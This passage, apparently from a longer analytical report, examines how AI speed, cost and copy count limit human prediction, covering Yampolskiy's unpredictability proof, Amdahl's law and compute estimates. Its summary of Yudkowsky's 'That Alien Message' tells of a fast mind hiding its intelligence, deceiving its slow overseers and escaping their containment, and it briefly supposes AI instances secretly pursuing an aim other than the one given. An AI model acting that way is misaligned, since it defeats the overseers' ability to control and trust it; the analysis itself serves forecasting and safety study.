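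An open email discussion followed, of which fifteen selected posts survive (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). In one, Hal Finney took up the common comparison between humans facing superhuman minds and insects facing humans. He argued that insects do predict us in a limited way, since a butterfly that avoids large animals has a working model of what a human might do to it. Similarly, he suggested, we might get a few simple things right about much greater minds. The point is fair but modest, because avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

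By this stage Vinge had settled on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge also discussed human minds copied into computers and sped up. He thought they would be only weakly superhuman and would not become much greater within themselves, but to the outside world they would still be a form of superhumanity.

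### Yampolskiy's proof

Two decades later, a computer scientist turned the chess argument into a formal claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
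2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

The first step, that the person predicts every decision, must therefore be false. A single wrong prediction is enough to make it false, so the proof does not rule out someone who foresees 99 decisions in every 100. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than guessing at random.

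The second step holds only for someone working unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the qualification "without machine aid", which is needed because a beginner with an identically set up second copy of Deep Blue could predict the first copy's moves. In the third step, intelligence is judged only by the decisions, regardless of how long they took.

Ignoring time matters a great deal for the example system. If "smarter" refers to the quality of thinking, the fourth step of the proof is false for this system. Each instance is only as able as a good expert, so a good expert could reproduce its decisions without contradiction, and the proof does not apply. Yet experts often surprise one another, and one who has spent a year on a problem can easily surprise one who has spent an hour on it. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between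 the predictor and the system, does not account for this. It implies that the example system should not surprise an expert at all.

Lack of time stops the expert. If an instance thinks for an hour before it acts, it does 100 hours of expert work, or two and a half working weeks. An expert who started at the same moment with the same information could follow the same reasoning to the same decision, but she would reach it two and a half weeks later. By then the instance would have done about 21 more years' worth of work.

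We can build a second proof on this, with speed in place of intelligence. To predict every decision before the instance made it, by doing the same thinking, a person would have to think at least 100 times as fast as people can. The proof's weak point is that prediction doesn't always require doing the same thinking. An accountant can often guess what another accountant will advise without working through the file, because she has seen many files like it. Such shortcuts work for familiar decisions but fail when the decision depends on something the instance discovered an hour ago.

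Yampolskiy also cites limits on prediction that don't depend on a program's speed or intelligence. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that some programs' behaviour is so complex that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. But Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible processes whose large-scale behaviour people can predict if they ignore the small-scale detail. In those processes, as in chess, the overall result is easier to predict than the steps.

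He also discusses "cognitive uncontainability", which is what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls it when no human mind could fully conceive of an agent's possible strategies. In the strong form, the agent can win by using options that people could not invent and would not understand if they saw them. A fast expert does not meet that description, because people could have invented its options given enough time. But the institute also describes the strong form as knowing facts that we don't and using them in plans that we would not recognise in advance as successful. After a few weeks of research, the example system could easily be in that position.

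The institute's historical comparison supports this. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, even though the two groups were biologically the same. The difference came from ten centuries of accumulated work. But much of that work was physical, and a larger population with better instruments did most of it, so the comparison doesn't show what thinking alone could have achieved.

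### A civilisation that thinks between signals

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humanity is the fast system. People have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in every thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. The pattern stops after about six weeks, leaving people with 4,194,304 bits of data. The next batch comes ten years later.

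Meanwhile, physicists and cryptographers work out that the data may be a picture of objects in a world with five dimensions. The second picture supports this theory, and the third forces a major revision. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as people expect.

Thousands of years later, people realise that the pictures show creatures trying to teach them the word for "rock". The senders, who are running our universe as a simulation, are not very bright and live far more slowly than humans. Humanity hides its intelligence, learns the senders' psychology and persuades them to grant access to their internet. It then solves their equivalent of protein folding, the problem of how a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape. Finally, it tricks someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines that build better machines. From the first conversation to the end, three days pass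 for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

The last line of the story attributes the victory both to being smarter and to thinking faster. The two advantages contribute differently at each stage:

| Stage of the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Working out the physics of the senders' world | Mostly time and numbers |
| Persuading the senders to give internet access | Time to plan each message, and senders who are easy to fool |
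| Solving their version of protein folding | About a century of work by exceptionally able people |
| Having the first machines made | Laboratories and an accomplice working at the senders' speed, and a design that works |
| Escaping notice throughout | Senders who are slow and also not very bright |

Yudkowsky writes that our own civilisation would manage the first stage, thinking of the right theory, if it had ten years to study each picture. He treats the higher IQ of the people in the story as an extra margin. Persuasion depends more on the difference in intelligence. If the senders were as intelligent as we are, extra time would still help us prepare every sentence, as it helps a lawyer or a confidence trickster, but we could not count on success. The humans in the story also breed clones of known geniuses to run the plan, an advantage that speed alone would not provide.

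The story's speed difference is also extreme. Half a billion years in three days is about 60 billion to one, while the example system's ratio is 100 to one. In three days, one instance of the example system does 7,200 hours of expert work, or a little over three and a half years' worth. All the instances together do about 360,000 expert-years, but no single chain of reasoning is longer than one instance's three and a half years. An instance would need more than eight days to give one picture the ten years of study that a single expert could give it.

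Yudkowsky's own moral is about evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He describes Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis and would need infinite computing power, to show how far people are from the theoretical limit. This comparison tells us little about fast minds of human quality. The *SEQ RERUN* summary of the story comes closer to their case when it claims that a huge team of human experts, examining a transmission bit by bit, could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

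If that is right, people who try to contain a fast system may badly underestimate what it can learn from a small amount of data. One extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but four million bits could rule out a great many, even when much of the data is repetitive. Thinking for longer extracts more from the same data, but it cannot extract information that isn't there. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He was also free to choose what the aliens' pictures contained, while real data often fit two theories equally well, and then somebody has to do another experiment.

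### What people could still predict

The most reliable predictions about the example system concern physical limits, because these hold for any mind. It will not send signals faster than light or, in an example Yampolskiy quotes, turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But these predictions rule out little that anyone was worried about. A new disease, a vast fraud and the theft of a country's secrets are all physically possible.

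Predictions about tasks that people already do, such as the company audits, are more useful because people know what the finished work looks like. People can also predict that the instances will achieve a broader aim if experts with far more time would probably achieve it. This assumes that the instances are pursuing the aim people gave them. If they are pursuing a different one, people will get the outcome wrong as well as the steps, as would someone who bet on a chess player who was secretly trying to lose.

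The steps a system will take toward an aim are much harder to predict than the result. Forecasters can list the likely methods, but a system that does thousands of expert-years of work every hour has plenty of time to find others. Inventions are even harder to predict. Someone who could describe a new battery in enough detail to build it would already have invented it, so forecasters can only predict something like "a better battery". Yampolskiy's proof uses the same reasoning, but here the AI doesn't have to be smarter than the forecasters. It only has to do work that nobody has done yet.

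The timing of discoveries is uncertain for a different reason. People seldom know even roughly how much work an unsolved problem needs, or how much of that work can be done in parallel. Suppose a discovery needs a million expert-years of thought. If the work divides perfectly among the instances, the system finishes in a little over eight days. If every step has to wait for the one before, a single instance has to do it all, which takes nearly 2,300 years. Most real discoveries must lie somewhere in between.

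## What speed, cost and number of instances each change

How quickly the example system finishes a large job depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Extra instances help only with work that can be divided, whereas faster instances help with any kind of thinking. Low cost affects which thinking people will pay for, but it doesn't make a job quicker.

### Speed

Speed gives a system serial depth, meaning that a single instance can quickly work through a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. In the example system, an instance does this 100 times as fast as a human expert. If it works the same hours as an expert, it completes 100 expert-years of dependent steps in a calendar year. If it never stops, it completes about 438, because a year has 8,760 hours and an expert works only about 2,000 of them. The lower figure is safer for yearly totals because it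 leaves the instance idle for more than three-quarters of the year, which is a reasonable allowance for time spent waiting for test results, data and people.

How fast an AI thinks depends on both the speed of its chips and the number of operations its thinking takes. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a neuron seldom fires more than a hundred or so times a second. People sometimes infer from this ratio of around ten million that machines must think enormously fast, but neither a single tick nor a single firing completes a thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations to write a single token.

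Counting words is a better way to compare speeds. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute. He measured OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 370 words a minute and the less capable GPT-3.5 at about 1,200. But a model that writes quickly may need many more words than a person to do the same task.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce only about 30,000 tokens in that hour. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second, one after another, which is about 12 times the human rate. It will finish in about 17 minutes if the task takes 100,000 tokens, but will need nearly three hours if it takes a million. The model therefore completes the task about 3.6 times as fast as the person in the first case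 and 0.36 times as fast in the second, although it writes at the same rate in both.

This is why the speed ratio counts finished work. It also makes sense only for work that both the AI and the human can do. A pocket calculator multiplies much faster than a mathematician, but the two have no speed ratio for proving theorems, because the calculator can't prove any.

Steinhardt's median forecast for a large language model of 2030 was five times human speed in words per minute, with a range from half to 20 times. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives a higher range in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes a powerful AI that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The example system is at the top of Amodei's range.

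Speed gives depth only if an instance can stay on track through a long chain of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest its tasks could measure. At 100 times human speed, 16 hours of work takes less than ten minutes. Newer models have probably gone further, but the example system is assumed to keep going for 100 expert-years, or about 200,000 hours.

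An operator who needs longer chains of reasoning can run fewer, faster instances. Steinhardt describes how to spread a model's calculations over more chips, so that one copy running *k*² times as fast replaces *k*³ ordinary copies. With *k* = 5, the example system's 100,000 instances would become 800, each 2,500 times as fast as an expert. Reasoning that takes an expert ten years would then take about a day and a half instead of 36.5 days, but the system's total labour would fall by four-fifths. Steinhardt thought the method should work in theory for speed-ups of at least 100, which is well above the 25-fold speed-up in this example.

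### Work that cannot be hurried

A fast thinker still has to wait for everything that is not thinking. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of a project's original time that a system can speed up, and *s* the speed ratio. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

For the example system, *s* is 100.

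| Share that can be sped up (*p*) | Speed-up of the whole project | Time for a project that used to take ten years | Highest possible speed-up at any *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 years | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 13 months | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10 weeks | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 40 days | 1,000 |

Suppose an AI can do a share *p* of a ten-year project 100 times as fast as people can, and the rest takes as long as before. A forecaster who puts *p* at 0.99 when it is really 0.9 will expect the project to take ten weeks, but it will take more than a year. Hardly anyone knows *p* that precisely. One per cent of ten years is about five weeks, perhaps made up of late deliveries and slow approvals that nobody had much reason to record. Once the other 99% runs 100 times as fast, those five weeks are half of the total. Long experience of how people do a job may therefore be a poor guide to how long a fast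 system will need for it.

In much of science, physical experiments determine *p*. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials that nobody can shorten. The example system compresses the other four years into about two weeks, so the drug takes six years and two weeks. A system a million times as fast would save only another two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's similar point that no AI can learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or bring forward an election that a constitution has fixed.

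Even research on computers has delays of this kind. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, though less so when the experiments are simulations. An instance that writes a program in a minute saves little time if the program then runs for a week. If people must approve the results, their reading speed matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

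Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, but a system with labour to spare can change it by redesigning the project. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that researchers with an abundance of thinking could get more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the rest. Suppose the six years of trials in the drug example consisted of three years on a drug that failed and then three on one that worked. No amount of thinking during the trials could have shortened them, but if the system had picked the right drug at the start, the whole project would have taken about three years.

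A simulation can replace an experiment only if somebody understands the process well enough to simulate it, and the most valuable experiments tend to investigate processes that nobody understands. Running experiments in parallel saves time only if none of them needs another's result, and it requires more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratory equipment and physical labour would slow research, but they still think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

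One of their reasons is that the slowest field does not limit how fast the others advance. Medicine could stall while mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology progressed quickly. This is a good reply to anyone who expects experiments to hold back all progress equally. It also means the new abilities would be very uneven across fields, and the early surprises would probably come from fields where *p* is close to 1. Software is one of these fields, and a software flaw can do harm without anyone having to build a laboratory.

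### Cost

People judge what expert thinking can achieve by the thinking experts have done so far, which is mostly what somebody was willing to pay for. In an example from Epoch AI, a programming error takes an engineer an hour to fix, at a cost of $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could fix it for $1 to $10.

Suppose a company has 10,000 old contracts. Checking one for overpayments takes an hour and has a 1% chance of recovering $2,000, so each check is worth $20 on average. The company would lose money checking them at $75 an hour, but at $5 an hour it would spend $50,000 to check them all and recover about $200,000. Any competent auditor could have done this work, but it was too expensive to be worth doing. The same drop in price makes it worthwhile to look for weaknesses in thousands of obscure programs, or to write a different fraudulent letter to each of a million people.

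The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling faster than the fourfold a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for computing costs. In one study they cite, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023. In another, it fell 13-fold a year on average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens on its release in late 2022, with a faster and better model that cost about $0.04 in early 2025, a 500-fold fall in less than three years.

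Prices have fallen partly because competing sellers accept lower profits. Profits can shrink only so far, so the fourfold rate may be a better guide to the long run. A task that costs $5 today would cost about 8 cents in three years at the fourfold rate and less than a quarter of a cent at the thirteenfold rate.

These figures are for a fixed level of ability, but buyers sometimes switch to more capable models. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a newer model uses five times as many tokens on a task, the price of the task only halves. Genewein and colleagues also warn that much useful work may require more advanced systems, which may need much more computing power. They add that in a contest such as attacking and defending computer networks, cheaper thinking gives both sides a reason to use far more of it.

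Spending at OpenAI has gone up as prices have come down. OpenAI (2026) reports that at the start of the year, its researchers made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. At Epoch AI's rates, that is about the cost of another engineer. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day, which would pay for at least nine engineers.

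The same rates give a rough price for the example system. If it does 10 million expert-years of work a year, at 2,000 hours each, the work would cost $20 billion to $200 billion at GPT-5's prices. Human experts would charge $1 trillion to $2 trillion, if ten million of them could be hired. If AI prices fell fourfold each year, the $200 billion would become about $3 billion after three years. GPT-5 cannot do all of this work, so the calculation shows only what this much work would cost if a model at that price could do it.

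Cheap thinking is worth less if the rest of the economy cannot use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, if coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the whole process 1.3 times as fast, coding must have been a little over a third of the work behind a release. The rest may be deciding what to build, testing it and persuading other people to accept it. The share is only an illustration, because coding activity is not the same thing as coding speed.

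The same thing happens when thinking needs equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that capital, such as laboratory instruments and pilot plants, complements researchers' labour, so each further addition of AI labour achieves less if the equipment stays the same. A chemical company that receives a thousand good designs for a new process still has only one pilot plant to try them in. It can at least try the best of the thousand, which may be much better than the one design it would have had before.

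### Number of instances

With 100,000 instances, each doing 100 expert-years of work a year, the example system does 10 million expert-years of work annually. A project that employs 30,000 experts for ten years, which is within the range Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence, takes 300,000 expert-years. The system can do that much work in 11 days. But if the project includes a chain of dependent steps that would take one expert the full ten years, the system needs at least 36.5 days.

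The general rule is simple. Let *W* be the total labour in expert-years, *D* the length in years of the longest chain at an expert's speed, *N* the number of instances and *s* the speed ratio. The project takes at least as many years as the larger of

*W* / (*N* × *s*) and *D* / *s*

The 300,000 expert-year project then works out as follows.

| System | Time to supply the labour | Time for the longest chain | Earliest finish |
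|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 instances at 100 times human speed | 11 days | 36.5 days | 36.5 days |
| Twice as many instances | 5.5 days | 36.5 days | 36.5 days |
| Half as many instances | 22 days | 36.5 days | 36.5 days |
| The original number, twice as fast | 5.5 days | 18 days | 18 days |

About 30,000 instances would be enough to finish the project in the minimum 36.5 days. Beyond that point, only greater speed would shorten it, so the system could give its other 70,000 instances to different projects.

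The longest chain of dependent steps is hard to estimate in advance because it seldom matters to people. A team of 30 experts would need 10,000 years to do the same project, so it would hardly matter to them that one part could not take less than ten. The chain becomes important only when there is enough labour to do everything else at once, which has hardly ever happened for a project of this size.

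Copies have some advantages that a human workforce of the same size lacks. Genewein and colleagues explain that an operator can copy an AI system's memory along with its program, and can stop an instance and resume it later without loss. Suppose one instance of the example system spends 3.65 days, or one expert-year, learning a new field. If the operator then copies it 100,000 times, every copy knows the field. Training 100,000 people to the same level would take 100,000 expert-years and many teachers.

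Copies may also be able to pool what they learn while they work. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, imagined a million copies that each learn from different conversations and then combine the changes to their parameters. If each copy learns at human speed, together they gain more than 2,500 years of experience in a day.

Current models do not normally learn in this way, because their parameters stay fixed after training. Genewein and colleagues list learning that continues during use among the abilities researchers are still trying to add. Until then, copies can share notes and files, which is useful but closer to what colleagues in an office do.

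An operator can also expand a digital workforce much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that maintaining Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Increasing the number of AI instances 20-fold might take a few hours if the operator diverts computing power from other uses, or some weeks if it has to install new chips. A forecast that assumes a field's workforce will stay roughly the same size could therefore be badly wrong within a month.

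### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

Ten million expert-years of labour will not produce a thousand times as many discoveries as ten thousand. Economists who study growth often describe the production of ideas with an equation of this form:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is the current level of technology and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent *β* is above zero because the easiest discoveries tend to come first, which they call "fishing out".

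If the whole example system joined a field with 10,000 human researchers, research labour would grow about a thousandfold. Progress would at first be about 1,000 times as fast if *λ* were 1, 178 times as fast if it were 0.75, and 32 times as fast if it were 0.5. These values of *λ* are illustrative, but they show that a forecaster who knew exactly how much work the system would do could still be wrong about the speed of progress by a factor of five or more.

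MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this type that includes both effects. In their model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit in what would take a century at the present rate of progress. They think AI could increase effort far more than that. Even in their conservative case, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. The model covers only thinking, so experiments and equipment would add delays.

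Economists inferred exponents like *λ* from human research, and copies of one AI system might duplicate each other's work less or more than people do. People duplicate work partly because they keep secrets from competitors and don't have time to read everything. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to exchange much more information, so a central planner could in principle give each instance a different task. But copies start with the same knowledge and habits, so they may all think of the same idea first.

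If the example system's 100,000 instances each pick one of 100,000 equally promising ideas at random, about 63% of the ideas will get at least one instance and the other 37% will get none. If the instances all pick from the same thousand ideas, at least 99,000 will get none. A planner can prevent this by assigning ideas from a list, but only if the list contains the good ones, and having 100,000 instances does not help if none of them would think of those ideas.

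Similar copies are also weaker at checking one another. If each checker misses one error in ten, independently of the others, three checkers together will miss only one in a thousand. But if 5% of errors fall into a blind spot that every copy shares, three copies together will miss slightly more than 5% of all errors, and a thousand copies will still miss at least 5%. Varied instructions or a second AI system with different training might reduce the shared blind spot. Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how far a group of similar models can do better by working together.

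### How many instances could run

Estimates of how many instances might run vary enormously, partly because they count different things. Karnofsky made one of the earlier estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, and Steinhardt based his on the generation of models that followed. Epoch AI and Amodei have since made more concrete estimates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covers actual use, reporting OpenAI's count of the time its researchers' agents spend working.

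| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | Copies of the first human-level AI, run on the computing power that trained it | Several hundred million, for about a year each |
| Steinhardt | Work by a model of 2030, with the computing power that trained it | 1.8 million years at human speed (range 400,000 to 10 million) |
| Epoch AI | Work that OpenAI's computers could do in 2025, on tasks within GPT-5's abilities | 7 million workers (range 400,000 to about 300 million) |
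| Amodei | Instances of a future powerful AI, on computers expected by about 2027 | Millions, each at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Help Net Security | Agents that OpenAI's researchers actually used in 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour |

Karnofsky and Steinhardt both reasoned that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains it already owns enough computers to run a great many copies. Steinhardt calculated that the computing power used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought. Karnofsky got a much larger number because he started from a report that used the human brain to estimate what a human-level AI would need, and assumed that it would arrive around 2036. Steinhardt, by contrast, extrapolated from existing language models and expected a shortage of written text to hold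 back the growth of training.

His 1.8 million years count work done day and night, so they equal nearly 8 million expert-years of 2,000 working hours each, close to what the example system does annually. But he measured work in words, and a model that needs ten times as many words as a person would finish only a tenth as much work.

Epoch AI's estimates of how many human workers OpenAI's computing power equals range from about 100,000 to about 80 million, depending on the method of conversion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make the models equal to about 80 million people. If a day's work instead takes as many tokens as GPT-5 uses on METR's software tasks, the models equal between 2.4 million and 24 million people. A third method divides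 OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's and gives only about 100,000.

Two less authoritative estimates are similar in size to Epoch AI's central figure. Milkweed's newsletter essay *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips equals an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 such chips for running its models in 2025. Running day and night, they would do as much of this work as about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me, uses other evidence, including AI companies' revenue, to estimate that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. This similarity supports Epoch AI's figure less than it appears to, because revenue measures what customers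 pay for, while Epoch AI was estimating what one company's hardware could do.

The example system therefore does a plausible amount of labour. Its 10 million expert-years of work per year are close to Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for one company in 2025. They are also at the low end of what Amodei describes, since a million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much. But it is unrealistic for every instance to be as able as a good expert at everything. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate covers only tks that GPT-5 can do, and that nobody could use these workers to replace 7 million employees.

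A company would need far fewer instances to affect AI research itself. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. The example system could match that number with a small fraction of its instances, even if they worked no faster than people.

Actual use is still well below these capacities. Until June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people did, but by September they worked about three times as many. These hours count the time agents spent running, which isn't the same as hours of finished expert work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Agents spent most of their time on coding, testing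 and keeping experiments running, and little on high-level planning.

According to Fortune (2026), a few of OpenAI's researchers are comfortable running many agents at once, while most are more hesitant. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, but eWeek notes that the available computing power had also grown substantially, so the agents may not be the only cause.

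MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the hardware to run them. At that rate, a population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would pass the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months. Growth would be slower if companies used some of the extra computing power to run larger and better models instead of more copies. But at the full rate, someone who spent a year studying what 100,000 instances can do would publish when there were 2.5 million.

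## When more thinking becomes a new ability

The claim that quantity can change a system's character means that enough extra thinking lets the system do things nobody could do before, even though each piece of the thinking is ordinary. This is a stronger claim than saying the system works faster. Much of what the example system does is not a new ability in this sense, since it does the same audits as people and finishes them sooner, like someone who has learned to type twice as fast.

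Whether more thinking amounts to a new ability depends partly on what counts as being able to do something. A useful standard is whether any person or organisation could get the same result while somebody still wanted it. If time didn't matter, the example system might have no new abilities, because an immortal expert with perfect patience could eventually reach the same results. But by that standard, an aeroplane would also have no advantage over walking, at least on land.

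Such changes are easier to see afterwards. People now say that human language differs in kind from the calls of other apes, but an observer of the earliest speakers might have noticed only a few more signals, in slightly longer strings. Extra thinking can produce new abilities in at least four ways: through thresholds, repeated attempts, selection and accumulation.

### Thresholds

Some work produces nothing useful until it is finished. A code-breaker who has tried half the possible keys to a message without success still cannot read any of it. Suppose a problem of this kind needs 100,000 expert-years. One expert working for 40 years would complete 0.04% of it, and a team of 1,000 would need a century. The example system would finish in less than four days, if the work divides well and no chain of dependent steps takes longer than one expert-year. It would have no answer until the end, although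 its thinking would be of the same kind throughout.

A hundred thousand people could also solve this problem in a year, though no one person could. But somebody would have to take them away from other work and spend $10 billion to $20 billion, at the engineer's rates used earlier, without knowing whether the effort would succeed. The example system could make about a hundred such attempts a year, so problems that nobody would have risked trying become ordinary projects.

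This makes forecasting harder when nobody knows how much work a problem needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks an open problem could take from 100 to 10 billion expert-years, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. If the work divides perfectly, she should give a thousand experts a 25% chance of solving it in ten years, and the example system about a 63% chance of solving it in one year. Given a hundred such problems, she could predict that the system would solve about 63 if it spent a year on each, but she couldn't predict which ones.

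### Repeated attempts

The formula used earlier for repeated tests, 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*, gives the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If a system makes *k* attempts at each problem in a set of equally hard ones, the formula also gives the share it would solve, which researchers call coverage.

| Chance of success per attempt (*q*) | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
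|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an attempt takes an expert a week, 10,000 attempts would take one person 200 years. The example system makes all 10,000 in 24 minutes with a tenth of its instances.

Whether more thinking becomes a new ability depends almost entirely on whether *q* is small or zero, and human experience is a poor guide to which it is. Suppose 50 experts have each spent a week on a problem and failed. If *q* were 1 in 1,000, all 50 would still fail about 95% of the time, so their failure is little evidence against a *q* of that size. As a rule of thumb, after *n* failures and no successes, *q* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 6% after 50 failures. A problem that looks hopeless to a profession may therefore be either impossible for the example system or solvable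 by it in a morning.

Shared mistakes limit coverage. If there is a 50% chance that the approach every instance favours cannot work, coverage can't exceed 50%, no matter how many instances try. Experiments would have to determine how closely real models follow the formula.

### Selecting the best

Many results vary in quality, with no clear line between success and failure. In these cases, making many attempts helps because somebody can keep the best one. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4.

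Suppose the instances design batteries that last 1,000 charging cycles on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The best of ten designs will last about 1,150 cycles, and the best of 100,000 will last about 1,440. If the system publishes only its best design, people who have studied its typical work will be surprised, even though the instances haven't gotten better at designing batteries.

The gain from more attempts depends heavily on how their quality is distributed. Some kinds of quality result from many factors multiplied together, which can make a few results far better than the rest. If the natural logarithm of quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100,000 attempts will be roughly 80 times as good as the median one. A forecaster who has seen only ten attempts can't tell how good the best of 100,000 will be.

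Selection also needs someone or something that can recognise the best attempt. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both follow bell curves, the top-scoring attempt out of 100,000 will on average be only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would do better choosing from just 100. If the correlation is zero, the top-scoring attempt will on average be no better than one chosen at random.

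Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human expertise to argue that experts learn to see what matters in a situation only if they get good feedback. In some fields, experienced people are not much better than beginners because they seldom find out whether they were right. The paper reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts chess masters, mathematicians and accountants among the professions that perform well, and court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly.

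An instance as capable as a good expert would presumably have the same difficulty. The example system might pick the best of 100,000 proofs quite reliably, but with 100,000 foreign policies it might do little better than choosing at random. Running faster doesn't help if it takes ten years to find out whether a policy worked.

### Building on earlier results

The first three mechanisms would work even if no instance ever learned from another. In accumulation, each piece of work starts from the results of earlier ones. *AGIs as collectives*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), describes how the rise of humans would look to chimpanzees. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, but millions did it together because culture made them much more capable as a group than any of them was alone. People today can use algebra and antibiotics, though their brains are much like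 those of ancestors who had neither.

Genewein and colleagues describe two processes by which more thinking becomes a new ability. First, people leave behind things that save others from thinking, such as textbooks, proofs and tools. Second, people specialise, which frees some of them to do work that nobody had time for before. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right books.

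Building on partial results can achieve much more than repeating separate attempts. If a safe has five dials with 100 positions each, there are ten billion combinations, and a thief who tries one a second may need 317 years. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief who is no cleverer can set the dials one at a time and keep each correct setting. This takes at most 500 tries, or about eight minutes. Research problems can be solved in the same way if people can recognise a correct intermediate result before they have the final answer.

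Accumulation can also change *q*. Before anyone had invented calculus, a good astronomer had almost no chance of deriving a planet's orbit from a law of gravity in a week. Physics students now do it as an exercise. So even if every attempt at a problem is certain to fail today, that may be because an earlier piece of work is missing, and the system can do that work first.

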